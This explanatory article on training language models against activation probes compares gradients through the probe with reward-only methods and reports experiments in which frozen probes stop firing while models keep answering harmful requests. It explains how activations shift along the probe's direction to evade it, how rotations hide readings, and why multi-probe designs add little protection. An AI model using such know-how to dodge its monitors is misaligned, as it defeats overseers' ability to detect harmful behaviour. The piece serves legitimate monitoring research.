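# Training language models against activation probes: gradients through the probe compared with reward alone

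## What is an activation probe, and how can its score enter training?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and outputs a score for some property, such as harmfulness or deception. Developers usually use probes for monitoring. Google runs them on user-facing versions of Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives low cost as the main reason. The model already computes its internal state when it processes a prompt, so the only extra work is running the probe. Checking every conversation with a second language model could double the cost.

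A developer can also use the score during training to push the model away from whatever the probe detects. With *gradient access*, the score is part of the training loss, and the training algorithm backpropagates through the probe to update the model's weights. Under *reward-only pressure*, the score changes the reward in reinforcement learning, and no gradient passes through the probe. With either method, the model may learn to evade the probe instead of dropping the behaviour, and researchers disagree about how much the choice of method matters.

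### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in a mid-sized model has a few thousand entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from them and adds it to them. The running total for each token is called the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is an activation, written h below. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

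Layers also move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at a given word depends on everything before it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use this in their deception probe. They place the same half-finished statement once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and they fit the probe only on the statement's tokens. Because those tokens are identical in both cases, any difference the probe finds must come from the activations.

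### The linear probe

The simplest probe is linear:

z = w·h + b

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, and the constant b shifts the total. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and z measures how far along it an activation lies. The probe fires when z exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is zero, the activations with z = 0 form a flat boundary between "harmful" and "harmless".

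To fit a probe, a researcher collects labelled examples, runs them through the model, stores the activations at some layer and looks for a w and b that separate the two classes. Logistic regression converts z into a probability and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A cruder method skips the fitting and sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Researchers choose the layer mostly by trial and error. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted a probe at each layer of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, and kept layer 20 because its probe did best on validation data. Each token in a response gets its own score, so a *pooling* rule reduces these scores to one by taking their mean, their maximum or an average with learned weights.

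Fitting the probe finds a direction w that separates the examples, but w may track something that only tends to accompany the property. Bajwa and Poesio recall that earlier probes for truthfulness failed on sentences as simple as negations. The score is therefore a proxy for the property even before any training against it begins.

### How good is a probe?

Lowering a probe's threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. The most common summary of a probe's performance, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it to plain accuracy because different kinds of probe produce raw scores on different scales, so no single threshold suits them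 all.

A monitor needs a threshold, though, and usually a strict one, since nearly all traffic is harmless. At a false positive rate of 5%, a million harmless requests produce 50,000 alarms. The more practical measure is therefore *recall at a fixed false positive rate*, which is the share of harmful cases the probe catches when the threshold is set so that, say, 1% of harmless cases trigger the alarm.

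The two measures can give very different results for the same probe. For example, suppose a probe scores 100 harmless responses and 10 harmful ones. All ten harmful responses score 5. Most of the harmless ones, 95 of them, score below 4, but the other five (perhaps lectures on computer security) score 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Each harmful response outscores 95 of the 100 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.95, which looks excellent. But if only one harmless response may be flagged, the threshold must be at least 9, and the probe catches none of the harmful responses. It catches all ten if five false alarms are allowed.

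The share of deceptive runs that a real probe catches can depend heavily on its threshold. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could detect AI agents that misreport what they did in simulated everyday tasks such as shopping and email. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%.

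AUROC can also be misleading once a model trains against the probe, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If training lowered every score by the same amount, harmful and harmless alike, AUROC would not change, but a monitor that kept its old threshold could stop flagging anything.

### A loss term with a gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The developer defines a loss, a number that falls as the model improves. The algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would change the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. This works for any quantity that is a smooth function of the weights, including a probe score, because the weights determine h and h determines z.

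Wehner and Fritz use the idea in its plainest form. Their loss is

L = L_LM + λ · p(h)

where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, p(h) is the probe's probability that the activations are toxic, and λ sets how much that probability counts. They leave w and b alone throughout, which makes theirs a *frozen probe*, so that only changes in the model can bring the second term down. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a variant in which each token of the model's own response costs max(0, 1 + z). The cost vanishes once z reaches −1, a little way inside the harmless side, and the model gains nothing by going further. That study compares frozen probes with *updated probes*, which its authors refit on the current model's activations after every training step.

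### A reward without a gradient

In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole responses, something scores them, and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this cycle with a reward model as the scorer and an optimiser that uses the scores to take gradient steps. The algorithms are called *policy gradient* methods, and the gradient in question is that of the probability the model assigns to its own words. The reward is only a number that determines how much to raise or lower that probability, so the scorer could just as well be a person.

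In a popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each is scored relative to the others. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a response's *advantage* as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four responses, the reward is 1 if the probe does not fire and 0 if it does, and the probe fires on two. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two responses with reward 1 get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the +1 responses and lowers it in the −1 responses. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a response, so the training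 signal does not show which words, let alone which activations, made the probe fire.

If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that reward. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*. They trained a model to write practice problems of a useful difficulty, using a probe's score as the reward, and found that a probe's accuracy on labelled examples poorly predicted whether it would work as a reward. A probe can classify well and still give nearly the same score to everything the model currently writes. Before training, they therefore measured the spread of rewards. A loss differentiated through the probe doesn't need this spread, because even a single response provides a gradient.

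Some methods neither pass gradients through the probe nor use reinforcement learning. Wehner and Fritz also had their model write five candidate replies to each prompt, then marked the one with the lowest toxicity score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

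### Adapters and the leash

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is one of two techniques that appear in experiments on both routes. It saves memory by leaving the original weights fixed. It trains two thin matrices for each large weight matrix it adapts, and adds their product to the large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that can mean training about 130,000 numbers instead of 17 million. Switching off the added matrices restores the starting model exactly, which makes it easy to compare the model before and after training.

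The other is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It penalizes the model for assigning different probabilities to next tokens than the starting model would, and a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Wolf and colleagues used 0.05 for coding problems and 0.1 for mathematics. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says the penalty is meant to keep the model close to where it started so that it does not exploit flaws in the reward, and notes that some recent work omits the penalty.

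Experiments differ in where they apply the KL penalty. GRPO in its original form applies it to the responses that receive the reward, while *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* applies it to a separate pool of harmless exchanges, to protect the model's ordinary abilities. In both cases the penalty depends only on output probabilities, so it does not discourage changes inside the model that leave those probabilities the same.

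### Three ways for a score to fall

Suppose a probe fired on most of a model's bad responses before training and almost never fires afterwards. The favourable explanation is that the model no longer produces such responses.

Alternatively, the model may still misbehave but write in a style or format that the probe never learned to flag. In this case, called *evasion by text*, the original model would also produce a low score if it read the same text. The weights may instead have changed so that the same harmful text now produces activations on the harmless side of the probe's boundary, which is called *evasion by activations*.

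Running the probe on the original model, while that model reads the trained model's responses, helps to tell the cases apart.

| Outcome | Bad behaviour | Score on the trained model | Score on the original model, same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour improves | Stops | Low | Low |
| Evasion by text | Continues | Low | Low |
| Evasion by activations | Continues | Low | High |

No probe can distinguish the first two rows, so an experiment also needs a separate human or machine judge of behaviour. Actual training runs can mix all three. Many studies add a *fresh probe*, fitted from scratch on the finished model, to test whether the property can still be read from the activations even though the old probe no longer detects it.

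A developer can also run the probe on an unchanged copy of the original model during training (*frozen-copy scoring*). *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) does this when rewarding a model for correcting its own factual errors. Wolf and colleagues do the same and point out that the reward then depends only on the text, so the model in training cannot raise it by shifting its own activations. The model can still evade the probe by changing what it writes.

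### Where the question came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2022, before most of the experiments, that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) was an early test of using a probe penalty to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Its corrected reward was R − λS, where R came from a reward model (a network that predicts which responses people will prefer) and S was a sycophancy score from a probe inside that reward model. Another model wrote up to 32 comments on a poem, and the highest-scoring one was selected. As the number of candidates grew, selection by R alone produced more flattery of whatever the user had said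 about the poem, while selection by the corrected reward produced less. The experiment provides little evidence about evasion, because the model that wrote the comments never changed and so could not adapt to the probe, although selection could still favour a flattering comment that the probe happened to miss.

The warning got its best-known name in 2025, when the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". Mowshowitz's rule was to train only on the model's final output, never on a tool's readings of how the model got there, because the model will learn to defeat the tool. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes both warnings, and neither quoted passage distinguishes a loss with a gradient from a reward without one.

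In February 2026, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished the two routes in a list of open questions about training on model internals. One question was how much harder a probe is to break when the model gets no gradient through it. Nanda suspected that the reward route is less of a concern, though it could still break the probe. Someone who replied guessed the opposite, that a gradient through one probe would probably defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach the model to evade probes it had never trained against.

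## What does each kind of training push the model to change?

Nanda and the person who replied were guessing at the outcome of long training runs, but the effect of a single update follows from the product rule of calculus. An ordinary reinforcement-learning update changes how likely the model is to write each response, while backpropagating through the probe changes the model's activations on responses it has already written. This separation is exact in the math but less clear in real networks, where most weights affect both the response probabilities and the activations.

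### Two terms in one gradient

Take a single prompt, and let P(y) be the probability that the model answers it with the response y. Let R(y) be the task reward for y, and s(y) the pooled probe score of the activations that the model has on y. Both P and s depend on the model's weights. If a developer wants a high reward and a low probe score, and λ sets how much the score counts, the quantity to maximise is the average

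J = Σ P(y) · [R(y) − λ · s(y)]

where the sum runs over every possible response. A change in the weights can raise J by making better responses more likely. It can also raise J by lowering the probe's scores on responses whose probabilities stay the same. Write ∇ for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to all the weights. The product rule gives one term for each possibility:

∇J = Σ ∇P(y) · [R(y) − λ · s(y)] − λ · Σ P(y) · ∇s(y)

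The first sum is the *text term*, which comes from changes in the probabilities while the scores stay fixed. The rest is the *activation term*, which comes from changes in the scores on fixed text.

Nobody can add up all possible responses, so training algorithms estimate these sums from samples. The activation term is already an average over responses, so a program can sample a few, compute ∇s for each and take the mean. The text term needs a standard identity, ∇P = P · ∇log P, which turns it into an average too:

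text term = average of [R(y) − λ · s(y)] · ∇log P(y)

The estimator that uses ∇log P is called the *score-function estimator* because statisticians call ∇log P the score function (no relation to the probe's score). Reinforcement-learning researchers also call it REINFORCE. The average of ∇s is called the *pathwise estimator*.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proves a general rule for the gradient of calculations that mix random draws with ordinary arithmetic. Each random draw whose probabilities depend directly on the weights adds a score-function term. Each loss that depends on the weights through differentiable steps alone adds a pathwise term. A probe on the model's own activations produces both terms, whereas scoring with a frozen copy of the model removes the pathwise term through the activations.

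### What each method leaves out

A policy-gradient algorithm such as GRPO samples responses from the model, computes R(y) − λ · s(y) for each one, and multiplies ∇log P(y) by the result, which it treats as a constant. This gives only the text term, and drawing more samples does not add the activation term because the algorithm never computes ∇s. GRPO's conversion of rewards into advantages changes only the constant. Direct preference optimization on probe-ranked pairs also omits the activation term, since the probe's scores determine only which response is labeled as preferred.

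Backpropagating through the probe leaves out the text term instead. The program samples a response, runs the model on it, calculates s(y) and differentiates it. Automatic differentiation cannot pass through the random choice of tokens (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*), so the program treats the sampled tokens as fixed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses this method on completions newly generated by the model at each step. No part of its probe loss directly makes a low-scoring completion more likely than a high-scoring one.

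The two routes look very similar in code. Leaving aside the task reward, the reward route minimises λ · s(y) · log P(y), using an operation called "detach" or "stop-gradient" to treat s(y) as a constant during differentiation. The gradient route minimises λ · s(y) without detaching anything.

The activation term specifies the direction in which to move the activations. For a linear probe, the slope of the score z with respect to the activation h is the probe's weight vector w, whatever the text. The gradient therefore pushes activations along −w, the shortest way across the probe's boundary. Nanda was referring to this route when writing of "strong gradient signals on how to break it" in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*.

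On fixed text, the gradient through a probe at layer 20 updates only the layers up to that point, because later layers don't affect the activations there. The text term updates every layer, because P(y) depends on all of them.

The same split occurs with the KL penalty. A common estimate of the divergence is log P(y) − log P₀(y), where P₀ is the starting model's probability. Like a probe score, it depends on the weights both directly and through the choice of y. Shah and colleagues showed that adding this estimate to the reward gives the correct gradient, while adding it to the loss gives no penalty on average. This is because the average of ∇log P equals Σ ∇P, which is zero since probabilities sum to 1.

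Only noise remains in the loss. In experiments on mathematics problems, placing the estimate only in the loss made training unstable at two of four penalty strengths for Qwen2.5-7B and three of four for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Putting an estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, up to a scaling factor. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also warns that differentiating inside the average yields only one of the gradient's two terms.

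Leaving a term out of the gradient is usually a mistake with a KL penalty, but it may be an advantage with a probe. The activation term raises J by changing the probe's readings on unchanged text, which is evasion by activations unless behaviour happens to improve too. An algorithm that omits this term estimates ∇J incorrectly, but it may serve the developer better, because the developer wants better behaviour and J is only a proxy for that.

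### An example with two responses

Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a prompt: a harmful one, H, with a probe score of 0.9, and a safe one, S, with a score of 0.1. They are equally likely and earn the same task reward, which can be set to zero. The model has two adjustable weights. One is the logit of H, which sets its probability: at 0 the model writes H half the time, and lowering the logit makes H rarer. The other weight, b, lowers every probe reading by b and has no effect on the text. (This b belongs to the model and is not the constant in the formula for a linear probe.)

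For the policy gradient, the slope of log P with respect to the logit is +0.5 for H and −0.5 for S. Multiplying each slope by its reward, −0.9λ or −0.1λ, and averaging gives

½ · (−0.9λ) · 0.5 + ½ · (−0.1λ) · (−0.5) = −0.225λ + 0.025λ = −0.2λ

Training therefore lowers the logit. Changing b does not change either probability, so its slope is zero and training leaves it alone.

Backpropagation does the reverse, changing b but not the logit. The score of a fixed response does not depend on the logit, so the slope of J with respect to the logit is zero. Each score falls by 1 for every unit increase in b, so the slope of J with respect to b is λ.

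After ten steps of either method with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the results differ. Policy gradient lowers the logit to about −0.2, and the probability of H falls from 50% to 45%. Backpropagation raises b to 1, so H scores −0.1 and S scores −0.9, but the model still writes H half the time. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 then no longer raises any alarms, although the probe's AUROC is still 1.

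The text term can also be read as the covariance between the probe score and the slope of log P, as *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The two probe scores lie 0.4 above and below their mean, and the two slopes lie 0.5 above and below theirs, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Policy gradient therefore responds only to differences between responses, and raising b leaves the covariance unchanged because it shifts both scores equally.

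The text term is also much noisier. If the model happens to write S, the raw reward is −0.1λ, which is negative, and this one update makes the safe response less likely. Averaging over many samples corrects this, and subtracting a baseline such as the group's mean reward helps a lot. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance of score-function estimates often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables, and a long response can contain thousands of sampled tokens. In the example, the pathwise estimate gives b its exact slope of λ from a single response.

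The units of b are arbitrary, so the slopes −0.2λ and λ do not show that backpropagation is five times as strong. If b lowered each reading by only a tenth as much, its slope would be 0.1λ. The coefficient λ is no better as a common scale, because in GRPO it cancels out of the advantages if only the probe score varies. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) applied one probe by both routes at once, gave the other monitors the same coefficient, and cautions that equal coefficients do not imply equal pressure.

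### Scores and yes/no verdicts

A monitor often outputs only whether the score exceeds its threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the output is 1 for H and 0 for S. Policy gradient can use these values directly, and the logit's slope becomes ½ · (−λ) · 0.5 = −0.25λ, slightly steeper than before.

Backpropagation gets no useful gradient from the monitor's 0-or-1 verdicts. As b rises from 0, the verdict on H stays at 1 until b reaches 0.4, then drops to 0. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The gradient therefore doesn't indicate that raising b far enough would stop the monitor from flagging H.

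Schulman and colleagues give the general conditions for using each estimator. The score-function estimator needs the probabilities to vary continuously with the weights, but the loss may jump from one response to another. The pathwise estimator needs the loss itself to vary continuously with the weights, which rules out a step function.

Developers who backpropagate through a probe therefore use a continuous score. The raw score z has the same slope everywhere, so the pressure to lower it never stops. The probe's probability flattens out at both ends, with a slope of 0.25 at z = 0 but less than 0.007 at z = 5. The more confidently the probe flags an activation, the weaker the push to change it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* avoids both problems with the loss max(0, 1 + z), whose slope stays at 1 until the loss reaches zero.

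### Weights that change both text and activations

Real models have many combinations of weight changes that act like the weight b. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a paper on compressing language models, proves that rotating the residual stream can leave a model's output unchanged. The rotation is applied to every weight matrix that writes to the stream and the reverse rotation to every matrix that reads from it, so the two cancel. Rotation preserves the length of each activation vector, so the normalisation steps between layers do not interfere. The proof covers models with one common kind of normalisation, and the paper shows how to convert models with another kind.

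If training rotates the activations and applies the reverse rotation to the weights that read them, the model's outputs stay the same. A frozen probe does not get the reverse rotation, so its reading can change. For example, if the probe's direction is w = (1, 0) and the activation is h = (3, 4), the reading w·h is 3. A quarter turn moves h to (−4, 3) and changes the reading to −4 without changing any output probability. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million independent directions of rotation. The policy gradient and the gradient of a KL penalty are exactly zero along all of them, but the gradient through the probe generally isn't.

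These rotations show that many different sets of activations can implement the same policy, which here means only a rule for assigning probabilities to text. So although one might argue that a model's activations are part of its policy, optimising the policy does not have to optimise the activations as well.

Most individual weights affect both the text and the readings. Suppose the model in the example has another weight, c, and raising it by one unit lowers every reading by 1 and the logit of H by 1. Policy gradient raises c with a slope of 0.2λ only because this makes the harmful response less likely, and the readings fall as a side effect. Backpropagation raises c with a slope of λ only because this lowers the readings, though it also makes the harmful response rarer.

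The side effects can also be harmful. Suppose instead that raising c makes H *more* likely. Policy gradient now lowers c, which raises the readings. Backpropagation still raises c with a slope of λ, so training against the harmfulness probe makes the harmful response more common.

In a transformer, the layers after the probe compute the next token from the activations that the probe reads, so training that shifts those activations may also change the text as a side effect. This probably helps to explain a result in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where the model's behaviour improved with updated probes even though the loss contained no text term for the probe. In one example, a model that had previously complied with a request for a bomb-making tutorial took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

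Policy gradient also changes activations as a side effect, since raising the probability of a response changes weights in every layer, including those that produce the probe's input. The forum post *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* therefore describes the reward's pressure on activations as indirect, but adds that a probe penalty could still matter because the reward favours any way of writing that happens to come with low-scoring activations.

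### Perturbing the weights instead of the text

The same author notes in a footnote that the argument about missing gradients holds for policy-gradient methods and not for every reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Evolution strategies* are a clear exception. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to train all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each iteration has four steps:

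1. Make several copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Have each copy answer the prompts, and record its reward.
3. Rescale the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Move the original weights toward the noise that earned high rewards and away from the noise that earned low ones.

The algorithm doesn't use backpropagation, but it can still estimate how b affects the reward if the reward includes a probe score from each copy's own activations. The average probe score is 0.4 for a copy with b raised by 0.1 and 0.6 for a copy with b lowered by 0.1. Their rewards differ by 0.2λ over a distance of 0.2, so the estimated slope is λ, the same value that backpropagation gives.

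*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) explains that policy gradient adds randomness to the model's actions, which for a language model are its choices of token, while evolution strategies add it to the weights. Both use a score-function estimator and need only the value of the reward. But random choices of token can reveal only the effects of different text, while random changes to the weights can reveal any effect on the reward, including one that works through the activations alone. Policy gradient therefore removes the pressure on activations because it compares different texts under the same weights. Keeping gradients out of the probe is not enough by itself.

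As the noise shrinks, the estimate approaches the ordinary derivative. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues proved this in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) for a broad class of objectives, including some with jumps, provided the noise shrinks fast enough as the number of weights grows.

Larger noise can carry some copies across a jump, an effect that backpropagation lacks. Salimans and colleagues compare this to blurring the objective. For the yes/no verdict in the example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to b moves some copies across the threshold, and the average slope with respect to b is about 0.6λ. With a standard deviation of 0.1, almost no copy crosses, and the slope falls to about 0.001λ.

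| Method | Slope for the logit of H | Slope for b | Can it use a yes/no verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | −0.2λ | 0 | Yes |
| Backpropagation through the probe | 0 | λ | No |
| Both together | −0.2λ | λ | Only in the reward |
| Evolution strategies with small noise | −0.2λ | λ | Yes, but b moves only if the noise can flip verdicts |

Evolution strategies are practical for training language models. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 perturbed copies of the model per iteration. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, they raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best GRPO run. Sarkar and colleagues made training with large populations about a hundred times faster by using low-rank noise, much as LoRA uses low-rank updates.

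Qiu and colleagues also argue that evolution strategies are less prone to exploiting flaws in a reward, because a solution has to work across many perturbed copies of the model. This may be true of fragile exploits, but it would not prevent an increase in b, which lowers the readings by the same amount in every copy. It is unclear how quickly the method would find such a change among billions of weights. Their experiments rewarded the models' answers, not probe readings, and Salimans and colleagues note that on general non-smooth problems the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of weights.

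Evolution strategies may also disturb the readings of a frozen probe that isn't used in the reward. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution strategies moved a model's weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did in the same number of updates. According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), most of this movement is random drift in directions that do not affect the task, but such drift could still change a probe's readings. Distance alone is a poor guide to the damage, though, as *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that nobody has shown it to be a general predictor even of how much a model forgets.

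## What happens when the gradient runs through a fixed probe?

Backpropagating through a frozen probe can push the probe's readings below the threshold within a few steps while the model still answers harmful requests. The most detailed evidence comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which researchers in Zurich and Tübingen released in September 2026. They examined both the models' behavior and how the activations moved during training.

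### The models and the training loop

The experiment needed models that comply with harmful requests. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 does so because its developer never trained it to refuse. Llama 3 8B Instruct normally refuses, so the researchers first applied *abliteration*, which removes the activation direction responsible for refusal.

The researchers fit the probe on 750 harmful and 750 benign responses sampled from BeaverTails, a public dataset with safety labels. Each token got the label of its response, so even the word "the" counted as harmful if it appeared in bomb-making instructions. The probe read the residual stream at layer 19 of 32. The researchers divided activations by their typical length at that layer, so that a typical activation was about one unit long.

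Training ran for 50 steps, each with four parts:

1. The current model answers 8 harmful and 8 benign prompts, writing up to 256 tokens for each. These prompts come from different datasets than the probe's examples.
2. The probe scores every token of the answers, and the probe loss is the average of the cost max(0, 1 + z), known as a hinge loss.
3. A KL penalty compares the model with its starting version on 16 benign exchanges. Its coefficient β is 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama.
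4. The program backpropagates the combined loss and updates LoRA adapters in every layer.

A full run uses only 800 answers. The loss includes no examples of refusals and no judge's verdicts on the answers, so the probe is the only source of information about harmfulness.

### Zero loss, harmful answers

The researchers measured behaviour with StrongREJECT, in which a judge model scores each response from 0 to 1 according to how much it helps with a harmful request. On 100 prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark, the average score stayed above 0.40 in the frozen runs for both models, although the probe loss fell to zero. No token can have a negative loss, so a loss of zero means that every token in the batch scored −1 or lower, which is clearly harmless by the probe's standard.

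Behaviour improved somewhat with a frozen linear probe. On 40 new harmful prompts, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.73 to 0.61 for Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.53 for Llama. From each run, the researchers tested the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability. This selection probably makes frozen probes look a little better than they are.

Even so, the frozen probe improved Llama about as much as direct preference optimization (DPO) on 750 pairs of benign and harmful answers, which reached 0.52. On Mistral, DPO did far better than the frozen probe and reached 0.15. The frozen probe's modest effect may have been a side effect of changing the activations.

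### How the activations moved

Before training, the linear probe's mean score was above zero on harmful responses and below zero on benign ones. During training both means fell, until the harmful mean was also below zero. The researchers plotted Llama's activations over the first five steps, which covered only 80 answers. The whole cloud of points moved along −w, the direction in which the score falls fastest, until the probe flagged no harmful responses. The harmful and benign points remained separable throughout.

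*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* also reports that activations moved across a fixed boundary while harmfulness remained linearly readable. It appears to describe an earlier version of the same experiment, so it does not independently confirm the result.

Probe scores also fell on benign answers, which suggests that the model evaded the probe by changing its activations. The KL penalty discourages the model from changing its benign answers, so new wording is unlikely to explain the drop.

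Frozen probes can also deteriorate when the model isn't trained against them. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe for information in the prompt while GRPO trained the model on a coding reward. The frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Such drift is a poor explanation for the harmfulness result, because the gradient through a probe pushes activations exactly along −w, and a coding reward has no particular tendency to do so.

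### The smallest shift that satisfies the loss

The shift needed to bring the loss to zero can be quite small. Suppose a token has activation h and score z = w·h + b, and training adds a vector d to the activation. The new score is z + w·d, and the token's cost is zero if

z + w·d ≤ −1

The product w·d is most negative, for a given length of d, when d points directly opposite to w. It then equals −‖w‖ · ‖d‖, where the double bars denote length. The shortest shift that works therefore has length

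‖d‖ = (z + 1) / ‖w‖

For example, if z = 2 and ‖w‖ = 10, the shift is 3/10 = 0.3. Because the study rescaled its activations, this would be about 30% of a typical activation's length. Merely crossing the boundary would take a shift of 0.2, and the margin accounts for the other 0.1. (The values of z and ‖w‖ are illustrative.)

The direction of the shift matters much more than its length. Activations in these models have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to w. A random shift of length 0.3 would typically change the score by only about 0.05, while a shift of the same length along −w would change it by 3. Backpropagation supplies the right direction, so the optimiser doesn't need to search for it.

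The same vector d can work for every token. Suppose harmful tokens score between 0 and 2, and benign ones between −4 and −2. Adding d to all of them lowers every score by 3, so the harmful tokens score between −3 and −1 and the benign ones between −7 and −5. The loss is zero, but the gap between the two groups is as wide as before. A fresh probe could separate them by keeping the same w and adding 3 to b. In the experiment, fresh probes separated the two classes about as well after frozen-probe training as before it.

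### Why training finds the shift first

Training pushes the activations of every token that still incurs a penalty in the same direction, −w, so contributions from a bomb tutorial and a phishing email add up, whereas changing the behaviour would require different words in each case.

The hinge loss also doesn't penalize moving benign activations along with the harmful ones. If a benign token's probe score drops from −2 to −5, its loss stays at zero. The model therefore doesn't need to learn the more complicated change of shifting activations only on harmful text.

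LoRA adapters seem well suited to this sort of uniform change. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined adapters trained on unrelated tasks, such as always choosing the risky option. Wang, Engels and colleagues recorded what an adapter in a single layer of Gemma 3 12B added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The added vectors nearly always lay along the same line, although their size and sign could vary. On some tasks, one fixed vector worked as well as the adapter.

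*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found similar constant shifts in 33 fine-tuned models, even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the shift. This probably would not work against a frozen probe, because there the shift directly lowers the loss, whereas in the other experiments it was a by-product of learning a narrow subject.

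The KL penalty does little to prevent such a shift. About a dozen layers follow layer 19, which the probe reads, and they have adapters too. If the shift disturbs benign answers, the KL penalty trains those later layers to compensate, which they can do without undoing the shift at layer 19.

Once all the scores are below −1, the probe loss puts no further pressure on any harmful answers that remain.

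### More probes and curved boundaries

A more complicated probe might be harder to evade, so the researchers also tested three alternatives. The first has a curved boundary because it reads ReLU(Eh + e), a set of learned features in which negative values become zero, rather than h itself. The second uses 16 linear probes and flags a token if any of them fires, so its harmless region has up to 16 flat walls, a shape called a polytope. The third, the non-linear polytope, applies 16 probes to the learned features.

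All four designs gave similar results when frozen. The table shows the harmfulness scores of the selected checkpoints on the 40 new prompts for the simplest and most complicated designs.

| Model | Before training | Frozen linear probe | Frozen non-linear polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Abliterated Llama 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The polytope did slightly worse on both models, but the differences are close to the noise. When the researchers re-evaluated the same checkpoints for another test, the scores differed from those in the table by 0.04 to 0.08.

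The geometry helps to explain why extra linear probes add little protection. Suppose K probes all give a token a score of 2, each has a weight vector of length 10, and every pair of weight vectors has the same cosine similarity c (0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they point the same way). A step against the sum of the weight vectors lowers all the scores together, and the shortest sufficient shift has length

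0.3 · √(K / (1 + (K − 1)c))

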